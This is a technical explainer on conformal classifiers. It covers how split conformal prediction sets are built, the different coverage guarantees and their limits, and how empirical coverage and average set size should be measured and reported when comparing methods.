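# Average set size and marginal coverage: measuring conformal classifiers, and what the two numbers leave out

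## What a conformal classifier returns and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of plausible answers, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it in the late 1990s. It works with almost any predictive model, including a classifier, which assigns each input a label from a fixed list. Given a photograph, an ordinary image classifier might output "fox", while a conformal classifier might output {fox, dog}. The user chooses in advance an error level, α, which is the share of sets allowed to miss the true label. At α = 0.1, at least 90% of the sets should contain the true label.

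A classifier that always returned every label would meet any coverage target but be useless. Researchers therefore compare conformal classifiers on both empirical coverage, the share of test examples whose set contains the true label, and average set size, the mean number of labels per set.

### From probabilities to sets

Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most common in practice, in 2002. It starts from an already trained classifier that outputs a probability for every label. The recipe below follows the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

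1. Hold out n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Pick a score function s(x, y), a rule that rates how badly label y fits input x. High means a bad fit. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold, q̂.
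4. For a new input, score every candidate label and return all those at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

Here is the whole thing once with made-up numbers. Let the score be one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, and suppose that 19 calibration examples produce these scores for their true labels, already sorted:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.63, **0.78**, 0.94

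At α = 0.1 the formula gives k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.78. A label enters the set if its score is at most 0.78, meaning its probability is at least 0.22. If the model outputs fox 0.55, dog 0.30, cat 0.10, wolf 0.04 and badger 0.01 for a new photograph, the prediction set is {fox, dog}. If it outputs 0.97 for fox, the set is {fox}. If it outputs 0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19, no label reaches 0.22 and the set is empty, which the procedure allows.

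In the example, 18 of the 19 calibration scores (94.7%) lie at or below the threshold, which seems like more than a 90% target requires. The n + 1 in the recipe raises the threshold to compensate for computing it from the calibration scores alone, without the new example's score. This correction is large when there is very little calibration data. With eight calibration examples at α = 0.1, the recipe calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores, so by convention the threshold is set to infinity and the classifier returns every label. At this error level, at least nine calibration examples are needed to exclude any label.

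### Four score functions

Only the score function varies in this recipe, so most named methods in this field are score functions. In the definitions below, $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of label y, $\hat\pi_{\max}(x)$ is its largest probability for any label, and r(x, y) is the rank of label y, where 1 is the most likely label.

**LAC** (least ambiguous classifier, also called THR) is the score from the worked example:

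$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x,y) = 1 - \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

It favours labels with a high probability in absolute terms, so one probability cut-off applies to every input.

**APS** (adaptive prediction sets) adds up probability from the most likely label down to the candidate:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{y' :\, \hat\pi(y' \mid x) > \hat\pi(y \mid x)} \hat\pi(y' \mid x) \;+\; u \cdot \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each input. The non-random version uses u = 1. APS tends to include a label when the labels ranked above it have little total probability, so inputs for which the model spreads its probability over many labels tend to get larger sets.

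**RAPS** (regularised APS) adds a penalty for low rank:

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; r(x,y) - k_{\text{reg}})$$

It favours the top $k_{\text{reg}}$ labels, and each further step down the ranking costs λ, which discourages long sets.

**SAPS** (sorted APS) discards every probability except the largest:

$$s_{\text{SAPS}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} u \cdot \hat\pi_{\max}(x) & \text{if } r(x,y) = 1 \\ \hat\pi_{\max}(x) + \lambda\,(r(x,y) - 2 + u) & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

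SAPS favours high-ranked labels whatever their exact probabilities because, as Boman (2026) explains in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, a model's small probabilities are noisy and may carry no useful information. SAPS is designed to give the top-ranked label the same score as APS.

The table shows how the four formulas differ on the output for the photograph from the worked example, with u = 1, λ = 0.1 and $k_{\text{reg}}$ = 1.

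| Label | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| wolf | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| badger | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.95 |

Numbers in different columns can't be meaningfully compared, because each score gets its own threshold from the calibration set. The gaps between numbers within a column matter, as does how a score on this photograph compares with the same kind of score on other photographs. All four scores rank the labels of a single input in the same order, but they cut off the ranking at different points, and the differences vary from input to input.

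### The guarantee

For any score function and any α, split conformal prediction satisfies

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is a new input and $Y_{n+1}$ its true label. The data may come from any distribution, n may be small and the classifier may be terrible.

The only substantive condition is exchangeability, which means that the n calibration examples and the new example are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so is a random sample without replacement from a finite pool. A calibration set from one hospital and test patients from another generally are not, because the distribution of an example then depends on its position in the sequence.

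Adding the new example's score to the 19 calibration scores makes 20. If no two scores tie, exchangeability means the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20 = 90%. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), so it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can make it higher. This probability is an average over draws of the calibration set, so coverage with any one calibration set will be somewhat above or below it by chance.

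That argument holds whatever the score measures. If a score ignored the photograph and gave each label a random number between 0 and 1, the threshold would settle near 0.9 and each label would enter the set with probability about 0.9. Coverage would be 90%, as promised, but on a problem with 1,000 labels the sets would hold about 900 of them. Coverage alone therefore cannot rank methods, and set size has to be measured too.

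Nor does a way around the recipe exist. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a new proof of a known result: any method that reaches its coverage target for all exchangeable data is itself a conformal method, for some score function. (Their result covers the general form of conformal prediction, in which the score may depend on all the data at once; split conformal is a special case.)

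The score function must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. If the model had been trained on the calibration examples, their scores would be too low, and so would the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that choosing between two models by their error on the calibration set also voids the guarantee. Tuning the λ of RAPS on the calibration set has the same problem, so λ needs separate tuning data.

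### Three kinds of coverage

The probability in the guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over all inputs and labels, so coverage can differ considerably between groups. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error level that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. If the two groups are equally large, the overall error rate is 5%, but he remarks that both could be unhappy with it.

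Class-conditional coverage asks for the target separately for each true label:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid Y_{n+1} = y\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every label } y$$

Class-conditional coverage matters when errors on some labels do more harm than errors on others. Vovk's example is spam filtering, where losing a real email usually does more harm than letting a piece of spam through. Standard split conformal prediction does not guarantee class-conditional coverage, but computing a separate threshold for each label, using only that label's calibration examples, does. Each label then needs enough calibration examples of its own. At α = 0.1, a label with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold and so appears in every set.

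Conditional coverage, the strictest of these, fixes the input:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for (almost) every input } x$$

Conditional coverage is also called object-conditional or test-conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why a user would want it with the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's response to a drug. Under a 95% marginal guarantee, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to keep overall coverage at 95%. A 22-year-old patient presumably wants a range that holds for people like them.

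Conditional coverage at every input implies marginal coverage, and so does class-conditional coverage for every label. Neither of these two conditions implies the other. Suppose wolves appear only in blurry photographs, each with a true probability of 0.9 for fox and 0.1 for wolf, and the prediction set for these photographs is always {fox}. Coverage is then 90% at each of these inputs but zero for wolves.

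### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Conditional coverage would settle most complaints about marginal coverage, but guaranteeing it without assumptions about the data generally requires large prediction sets. Vovk proved this for classifiers, and Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a counterpart for numerical predictions in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Any procedure that achieves conditional coverage for every possible distribution must include each label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. With K labels, the expected set size at those inputs is therefore at least (1 − α)K.

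The intuition comes from a particular photograph of a fox, one that will never occur again pixel for pixel, and an absurd label for it, such as badger. Suppose another world differs from ours only in that, once in a billion draws, nature produces exactly this photograph with the label badger. The photograph never occurs there in any other way, so its true label is always badger, and a procedure with conditional coverage must include badger in its set at least 90% of the time. But a few thousand examples from that world will almost certainly look just like examples from ours, so the procedure must behave the same way in both, up to a tiny difference in probability. That difference shrinks to zero as the event becomes rarer, so the procedure must include badger at least 90% of the time in our world too. The same argument applies to every other label.

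The theorem implies that a procedure with guaranteed conditional coverage must return uninformative sets on every distribution in which exact inputs do not recur, however smooth the distribution is. Tibshirani and colleagues state the bound by comparison with a trivial method, which returns all labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. At an input that does not recur, no method with guaranteed conditional coverage has a smaller expected set size than the trivial method.

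A weaker requirement hardly helps. Barber and colleagues, working with numerical predictions, asked only for coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to get this is to run an ordinary marginal method at the much stricter error level αδ. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, this means aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, which makes the intervals very wide. Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better.

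Conditional coverage is hard to guarantee because the data rarely contain repeated observations of the same input. If the input takes only a few possible values, each with plenty of calibration examples, a separate threshold per value gives conditional coverage. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the impossibility result to inputs that are technically discrete but so varied that most values are unlikely to appear in the sample. Sorting inputs into a modest number of groups before calibration gives coverage within each group, which Lei and Wasserman proposed under the name local validity. Assumptions about the distribution can also give conditional coverage. For example, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exact conditional coverage if the errors are normal with constant variance. Without such assumptions, a user can still estimate how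 far a given classifier falls short of conditional coverage, which is the purpose of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

### A running example

A small artificial problem will make the later comparisons concrete. It has five labels and two kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | True probabilities of the five labels, most likely first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.98, 0.02, 0, 0, 0 |
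| Hard | 20% | 0.34, 0.24, 0.18, 0.14, 0.10 |

The probability of each label varies from input to input. An easy input might be a sharp photograph of what looks like a fox, with a 2% chance that it is a dog, while a hard one might be a photograph taken at dusk through a hedge.

The model outputs these true probabilities, so any unevenness in the sets must come from the score function and the threshold. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idealisation, giving the procedure the true distribution in place of an infinitely long run of training data. The error level is 0.1, so the target coverage is 90%. A classifier that returned only its top label would be right on 98% of the easy inputs and 34% of the hard ones, or 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 85.2% overall, which is 4.8 percentage points below the target.

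## Measuring empirical coverage

With m labelled test examples that played no part in training or calibration, empirical coverage is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\,Y_i \in C(X_i)\,\}$$

The indicator equals 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 if not. Even with correct code, empirical coverage rarely equals 1 − α exactly because, as Boman points out, the calibration and test sets are both finite.

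### Two sources of chance

Once calibration has fixed the threshold, a classifier's true coverage is the share of all future examples whose sets would contain the true label. This depends on which n examples were in the calibration set. If they were unusually easy, the threshold will be too low, and coverage will stay below the target until someone recalibrates the classifier.

An exact formula describes this effect. Express each score as the share of the population that scores at or below it. If no scores tie, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the score function. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so true coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution. Writing l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, where the brackets mean "round down", gives k = n + 1 − l and

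$$\text{true coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l)$$

Vovk derived this in 2012. The model, the data and the number of labels don't appear in it.

At α = 0.1, true coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution for a calibration set of 100, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. For a set of 1,000, the distribution is Beta(901, 100) and the standard deviation falls to 0.95 points. For 10,000, it falls to 0.30 points. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider 1,000 examples enough for most purposes, because true coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates that keeping coverage within one point of a 90% target with 95% probability takes 3,448 calibration examples, and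 keeping it within half a point takes 13,821.

The test set adds its own noise. For a fixed true coverage, the number of hits among m independent test examples is binomial, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The two sources together make the count beta-binomial, and the standard deviation of empirical coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{l\,(n+1-l)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)} \cdot \frac{n+m+1}{m}}$$

The first fraction is the variance from calibration, and the second is the factor by which the finite test set inflates it. At α = 0.1, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

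| Calibration examples | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples | Unlimited test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.10 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) gives a million test points as enough to make the binomial part of the variation in empirical coverage negligible, but the ratio of test to calibration examples matters more than the absolute number. Ten test examples per calibration example already bring the standard deviation within 5% of its floor, so with 100 calibration examples, going beyond 1,000 test examples barely reduces it further.

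### Is 88.5% bad luck or a fault?

Suppose a conformal classifier with a 90% coverage target is calibrated on 1,000 examples and covers 88.5% of 1,000 test examples. A correct implementation has an expected coverage of 90.01% with a standard deviation of 1.34 points, so this result is 1.1 standard deviations low. The exact probability of coverage this low or lower is about 0.14, or one run in seven (`scipy.stats.betabinom.cdf(885, 1000, 901, 100)` in Python). A benchmark with 20 independent runs of a correct implementation should therefore contain about three such results.

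With 10,000 calibration examples and 10,000 test examples, the same 88.5% would be 3.5 standard deviations low, which happens by chance only a few times in 10,000. The tester should look for a fault, such as training examples in the calibration set, a threshold taken at the wrong rank, or test data from a different source.

An unlucky calibration set still lowers coverage for whoever deploys the classifier. If h of the m test sets contained the true label, the next set will contain it with probability (k + h)/(n + m + 1), by a formula in Marques' proof. In the first case that is (901 + 885)/2,001 = 89.3%, so the best estimate of the classifier's true coverage lies between the measured 88.5% and the target. Had the 88.5% come from 100,000 test examples, the estimate would be 88.5%. Even that would not indicate a fault, since about 6% of calibration sets of 1,000 give coverage that low. Calibrating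 on more data would make such a shortfall less likely.

### What repeated splits can show

Many researchers pool their calibration and test data, split the pool at random R times, calibrate and test on each split, and average the results. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this as a check on the code. It takes little compute, because the scores need computing only once. Averaging divides the standard deviation of coverage by √R, so 100 splits with 1,000 examples on each side bring it down to 0.13 percentage points. An average of 88.5% would then be 11 standard deviations below a 90% target, which almost certainly means there is a fault.

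That calculation treats the splits as independent, which is valid for coverage even though they all reuse the same data. If no scores tie, coverage depends only on the order of the scores, and each shuffle randomizes that order independently of the others.

For any pool of distinct scores, the expected coverage over random splits is exactly k/(n + 1), however good the model is and whether or not the pool resembles the data users will meet. An average close to 90% is therefore evidence only that the code is correct. The average also doesn't show the spread in coverage between splits, which matters because a user who calibrates once gets only one draw from that spread. Reports should therefore include the standard deviation or a histogram of coverage over splits.

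Shuffling also erases any difference between the calibration data and later data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models for detecting chronic kidney disease met a 90% target on test data from the dataset that supplied their training data. On records from a separate hospital database, all five covered between 20.6% and 24.7%. If the researchers had shuffled the two sources together before splitting, average coverage would have come out near 90%. (The fifth model reached only 80.3% on the original dataset. The study blames its miscalibrated probabilities, but the guarantee holds for any model, so chance, a coding fault or mismatched data are likelier explanations.)

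### Should papers report coverage?

Boman thinks coverage "need not be reported as an evaluation metric", because with a correct implementation and a reasonably large calibration set, any deviation from 1 − α comes from chance or from a bug. This view is right that coverage does not rank methods. A method that covers 90.3% is no better than one that covers 89.8%. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) takes a similar view, treating coverage as a constraint to satisfy and giving no credit for any excess. If excess did earn credit, a smaller valid set could hardly ever beat a larger one, because the larger one usually covers more.

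Some papers score methods on the distance between empirical coverage and the target. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) includes this distance among its metrics and also splits it into over-coverage and under-coverage, because a single gap can obscure under-coverage. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, even a perfect method would miss the target by about 1.1 points on average, by chance alone. The metric is informative when methods use calibration data differently, as semi-supervised ones do, because the spread of their coverage may then differ. Between two ordinary score functions, differences in the metric are mostly due to chance.

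Papers more often report coverage without scoring it. Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, tested nine image classifiers over ten random splits, and every conformal method covered between 89.9% and 90.1%. Boman would leave out these near-identical numbers. But the same table includes a baseline that skips calibration and adds labels until their probabilities reach the target. It covered 88.6% to 89.7%, and its sets were smaller than those of APS for every classifier. Without the coverage column, a reader could not tell that the baseline had missed its target.

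The best reason to report coverage is that implementations are often wrong. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) audited thirteen Python and R packages in November 2026 and found about thirty faults. Fifteen of them lowered coverage, or broke a similar guarantee, without warning. The basic split conformal routines of the four main libraries (MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP) passed every coverage test, and the faults were in options, newer modules and time-series methods. Manokhin wrote a competing package and used mostly synthetic data, but in the five libraries he read in detail, he traced each fault to a line of code and wrote a script to reproduce it.

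One of these faults affected TorchCP's SAPS with randomisation switched off. The library gave the top label a score of 0 during calibration but a score equal to its probability during prediction. On a problem with ten classes and a 90% target, coverage was 33.8% and the average set held 0.63 labels, against 1.90 for a correct version. A benchmark that reported only set sizes would have ranked the broken method first. With 100 classes, the same code had 90.4% coverage, so a developer testing it could easily have missed the fault. PUNCC's APS and RAPS capped the size of each set at the number of inputs in the call. Coverage was 89% with five inputs per call but 45% with one, and a deployed system might well pass one input at a time.

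So Boman's conclusion depends on a condition that readers can't check without the coverage figure he would omit. Coverage belongs in the table as evidence that the size comparison is fair, though it won't reveal every bug. A bug that distorts the score in the same way during calibration and prediction leaves coverage on target and only makes the sets larger.

### Coverage above the target

With 1,000 calibration examples, rounding k up adds less than 0.1 points to expected coverage, but ties can add much more. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues bounds the total excess by 1/(n + 1) plus the probability of a tie. A threshold admits either all the examples that share a score or none of them, so coverage jumps when many share one. In Boman's example, setting u = 0 in the APS formula means the top label always scores 0. A model whose accuracy is above 1 − α then gets a threshold of 0,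 and coverage equals the model's accuracy, however far that is above the target.

The running example shows the same thing for u = 1. Here are three versions of APS at a 90% target, with a very large calibration set:

| Version of APS | Set for easy inputs | Set for hard inputs | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Top label (91.8% of the time) or empty | Top four labels | 90.0% | 1.53 |
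| Not randomised | Top label | Top four labels | 96.4% | 1.60 |
| Not randomised, extra label | Top label | All five labels | 98.4% | 1.80 |

Without randomisation, the top label of every easy input scores 0.98, and it is the true label for 78.4% of all examples. Another 18.0% of examples have a true label that scores less. Coverage therefore jumps from 18.0% to 96.4% when the threshold reaches 0.98, and no threshold gives 90%. The bottom row follows the APS procedure in Angelopoulos and Bates, which avoids empty sets by also including the label that brings the running total up to or past the threshold. For hard inputs, that is the fifth label.

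Randomisation spreads out the tied scores. The top label of an easy input now scores 0.98u and enters the set only if that score is at most 0.9. Coverage falls to exactly 90%, but only because 8.2% of the easy inputs get an empty set.

Manokhin measured the effect in software libraries. At a 90% target with ten classes, MAPIE's default APS covered 97.5% and its default RAPS 96.9%. Neither default randomises, and their sets averaged 2.05 and 2.11 labels, about 20% more than the 1.73 of randomised versions. In a separate test, PUNCC's non-randomised APS covered 99.2%. Chance can't explain MAPIE's figures. With 5,000 calibration and 50,000 test examples, the standard deviation of coverage is 0.44 points, so 97.5% is about 17 standard deviations above the target. Manokhin's estimate of about 0.2 points seems to leave out variation from the calibration draw. He calls these defaults choices, not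 errors, because the coverage guarantee still holds.

Missing randomisation does not raise coverage by itself. Boman explains that any constant u gives the usual guarantee, as long as calibration and prediction both use it and ties are rare. Consistent with this, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) found tight coverage for non-randomised APS, though its sets were still large. Manokhin's synthetic scores are continuous and shouldn't tie, so MAPIE's excess coverage probably comes from handling the last label differently in calibration and prediction. With MAPIE's opposite setting, which leaves that label out, APS covered only 81.5%. The excess also shrinks as the number of classes grows, with coverage of 92.3% at 100 classes and 90.0% at 1,000, presumably because one more label adds little probability to a set that already holds dozens.

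### Putting set sizes on equal terms

A method can always raise its coverage by adding labels to its sets, so average set sizes measured at different coverage are not comparable. In the running example, randomised APS has smaller sets than the non-randomised version, averaging 1.53 labels against 1.60. But the non-randomised version covers 6.4 percentage points more, and many users would accept 0.07 extra labels for that. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) raises the same problem for numerical predictions, where a wider interval may reflect a worse method or just over-coverage from rounding and ties.

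It solves this by randomising the threshold, an idea from Vovk and others known as smoothed conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9. The procedure uses the 901st smallest score as the threshold with probability 0.9 and the 900th with probability 0.1, and breaks ties at random. Every method then has expected coverage of exactly 90%.

Randomising the sets is good for benchmarks but awkward in use. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) notes that patients would not want a diagnosis that changes with the random seed. Its main experiments use deterministic sets, and supplementary experiments repeat the comparison with randomised ones. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets* offers a compromise in which the random number is reproducible, so identical patients get identical sets.

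Researchers who prefer deterministic sets can run each method at many error levels and compare sizes at the same achieved coverage instead of the same α. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) likewise treats size as a curve over error levels. Matching coverage this way fails when ties leave a gap in the coverage a method can reach, as with non-randomised APS above. Using the same splits for every method also reduces noise, though not completely, because an unusually easy calibration set then tends to lower all the thresholds together. In one of Manokhin's runs, LAC covered 90.9% with 1.23 labels and randomised APS covered 89.9% with 1.73. Chance can produce a one-point difference in coverage, but LAC had smaller sets despite covering more, so the size comparison is safe here.

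## Measuring average set size

Average set size is the mean number of labels per prediction set over the m test examples:

$$\overline{|C|} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|C(X_i)|$$

Here |C(Xᵢ)| is the number of labels in the set for example i, and an empty set counts as zero. Unlike coverage, average set size can be computed without the true labels, so the operator of a deployed system can track it on live inputs.

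The Beta distribution predicts how much coverage varies by chance. Average size has no such formula, because its variation depends on the model and the data, but you can measure that variation by repeating the random split. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) calibrated LAC at a 95% target on 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and tested it on another 20,000. Over 100 random splits, the average size was 2.27 labels, give or take 0.05.

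### True labels and false labels

Every label in a prediction set is either the true one or a false one. Averaging over the test set gives

$$\text{average set size} = \text{average number of false labels per set} + \text{empirical coverage}$$

Vovk and colleagues prove the same relation for expected values, with 1 − α as the coverage term. *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2018) extends it to classifiers that use a separate threshold for each label.

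If two methods have equal coverage, the one with the smaller average set size includes fewer false labels on average, by exactly the difference in size. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) uses this to prove that its sets are smaller on average than standard ones, comparing only how often each method includes false labels.

Subtracting coverage from average set size can make the difference between two methods look much larger. In Manokhin's run described above, randomised APS produced sets that were 41% larger on average than LAC's, but they contained 2.6 times as many false labels (an average of 0.83 per set, against 0.32 for LAC).

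Counting only false labels can also make a difference between methods disappear. In the running example, non-randomised APS has slightly larger sets than randomised APS, but both average about 0.64 false labels per set, so nearly all the extra labels are true ones.

However, the subtraction does not make up for missed coverage. TorchCP's faulty SAPS code produced an average of only 0.29 false labels per set, compared with about 1.0 for a correct version.

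Since the number of false labels can't be negative, average set size can't fall below empirical coverage on the same test set. A results table that lists an average size below the coverage contains an error.

### Why averages from different papers rarely compare

Average size depends heavily on the classifier underneath. Melki, Diallo and colleagues (2024), in *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification*, point out that an inaccurate model can still reach 90% coverage, but only with much larger sets. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) attributes average size to the quality of the score function and, through it, to the accuracy and calibration of the classifier. (A classifier is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.7.)

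Wang and colleagues' results for LAC at a 95% target show how much the task and the model matter:

| Task and model | Possible labels | Average set size | Sets with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet152-v2 | 1,000 | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, ViT-h-14 | 1,000 | 1.29 | 22.4% |
| Kidney cell images, ResNet-50 | 8 | 2.65 | 78.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2.43 | 67.5% |

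With the same score function and target throughout, a better model cuts the average set size on ImageNet by 43%. The number of labels also matters, though not in a simple way. An average of 2.43 is poor when there are four possible answers, because the sets rule out fewer than half of them, whereas sets that average 2.27 labels out of 1,000 rule out 99.8%.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine set size either. Boman tested several models on ImageNet and averaged set size over error levels up to each model's error rate. APS with a small fixed u gave an average of 15.5 labels for ResNet-50 (76.2% accurate) and 26.2 for EfficientNet-B0 (77.7% accurate). Boman concludes that averages from different papers usually can't be compared unless the model can be replicated exactly. Researchers who propose a new score function should therefore rerun the older ones on their own model.

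Some authors rescale set size to account for the number of labels. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders with three possible diagnoses, computes log₂(3/size) for each set. This gives 1.58 bits for one label, 0.58 for two and 0 for all three. Replacing 3 with the number of labels in each task would put different tasks on one scale, but it would not correct for differences between models. The formula is also undefined for an empty set, so the study needs a separate rule for those.

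### What the mean leaves out

Suppose that one method always returns two labels, while another returns one label for 90% of inputs and 11 labels for the other 10%. Both average 2.0 labels, but their medians are 2 and 1, and a histogram of set sizes would show the difference. The first method always leaves the user to choose between two labels, while the second gives a single label for most inputs but barely narrows the options for the rest. The second method's average is also noisier. With 1,000 test examples, it has a standard error of about 0.1 from test-set sampling alone, whereas the first method's average doesn't vary.

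In real results too, methods that return more than one label about equally often can have very different average set sizes. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison includes an uncalibrated baseline like the one in Karimi and Samavi's tests. The baseline returned more than one label for 46.0% of images and LAC did so for 46.6%, but their average set sizes were 45.0 and 2.27. A few enormous sets cause the difference, so the mean alone is a poor guide to the set size for a typical image.

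The share of singletons is the measure most often reported alongside the mean. Melki and colleagues call it informativeness, and *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats it as a proxy for usability. The method that produces the most singletons is not always the one with the smallest average set size. Melki and colleagues cite earlier experiments on neural networks in which LAC gave the smallest sets but a margin score gave the most singletons. The margin score compares the candidate label's probability with the highest probability among the other labels.

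A singleton can also be wrong. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) warns that a method may return many small sets that miss the true label, and recommends reporting the coverage of those small sets as well as their share. In the example above, if coverage is 90% and every 11-label set contains the true label, then all the misses are singletons, and 11% of the singletons are wrong.

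*Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ahamed, Amireskandari and colleagues, 2025) combines set size and correctness in one number, "correct efficiency", which is the share of all prediction sets that contain only the correct label. The paper uses it to compare ways of altering the training images for two networks that grade eye disease. For one of the networks, the contrast-enhancement method CLAHE gave both the lowest correct efficiency and the largest average set. The test set had 501 images, so each share has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, and small differences between methods may be due to chance.

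### Ten criteria of efficiency

Vovk and colleagues list ten ways to measure how small prediction sets are. Five depend on the error level α, and each has a counterpart that uses p-values and does not depend on α. The p-value of a candidate label is roughly the share of calibration examples whose true labels fit at least as badly as the candidate does. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds α.

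| At one error level | What it averages over the test set | Partner without an error level |
|---|---|---|
| Number (N) | Labels in the set, i.e. ordinary set size | Sum of all p-values (S) |
| Multiple (M) | Whether the set has more than one label | Second-largest p-value (U, unconfidence) |
| Excess (E) | Labels beyond the first | Sum of all p-values except the largest (F, fuzziness) |
| Observed multiple (OM) | Whether the set has any false label | Largest p-value of a false label (OU) |
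| Observed excess (OE) | False labels in the set | Sum of the p-values of false labels (OF) |

Smaller values are better for all ten criteria. Computing the "observed" criteria requires the true labels of the test examples. Observed excess equals average set size minus coverage, by the identity above.

In each pair of criteria, the one that doesn't depend on the error level equals the other averaged over all error levels from 0 to 1. Boman suggests integrating average set size over all error levels and knows of no earlier metric that combines size and error level in one number, but this integral is the S criterion. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (2022) prefers fuzziness to average size, which it calls "a coarse criterion of efficiency", because small changes to an algorithm can change the sets substantially.

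Vovk and colleagues argue that six of the ten criteria reward a classifier for ignoring real differences between labels. Their example has a single input, three labels with true probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an error level of 0.2. A classifier that scores labels by their true probabilities always returns the two most likely labels, for a coverage of exactly 80%.

Now take a classifier that prefers the top label and treats the other two as tied. With ties broken at random, it returns the top label alone 40% of the time and all three labels 60% of the time. Its coverage is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 80%, the same as before. The comparison comes out as follows:

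| | Uses all the probabilities | Ties the two less likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with more than one label | 100% | 60% |
| Average set size | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| False labels per set | 1.2 | 1.4 |

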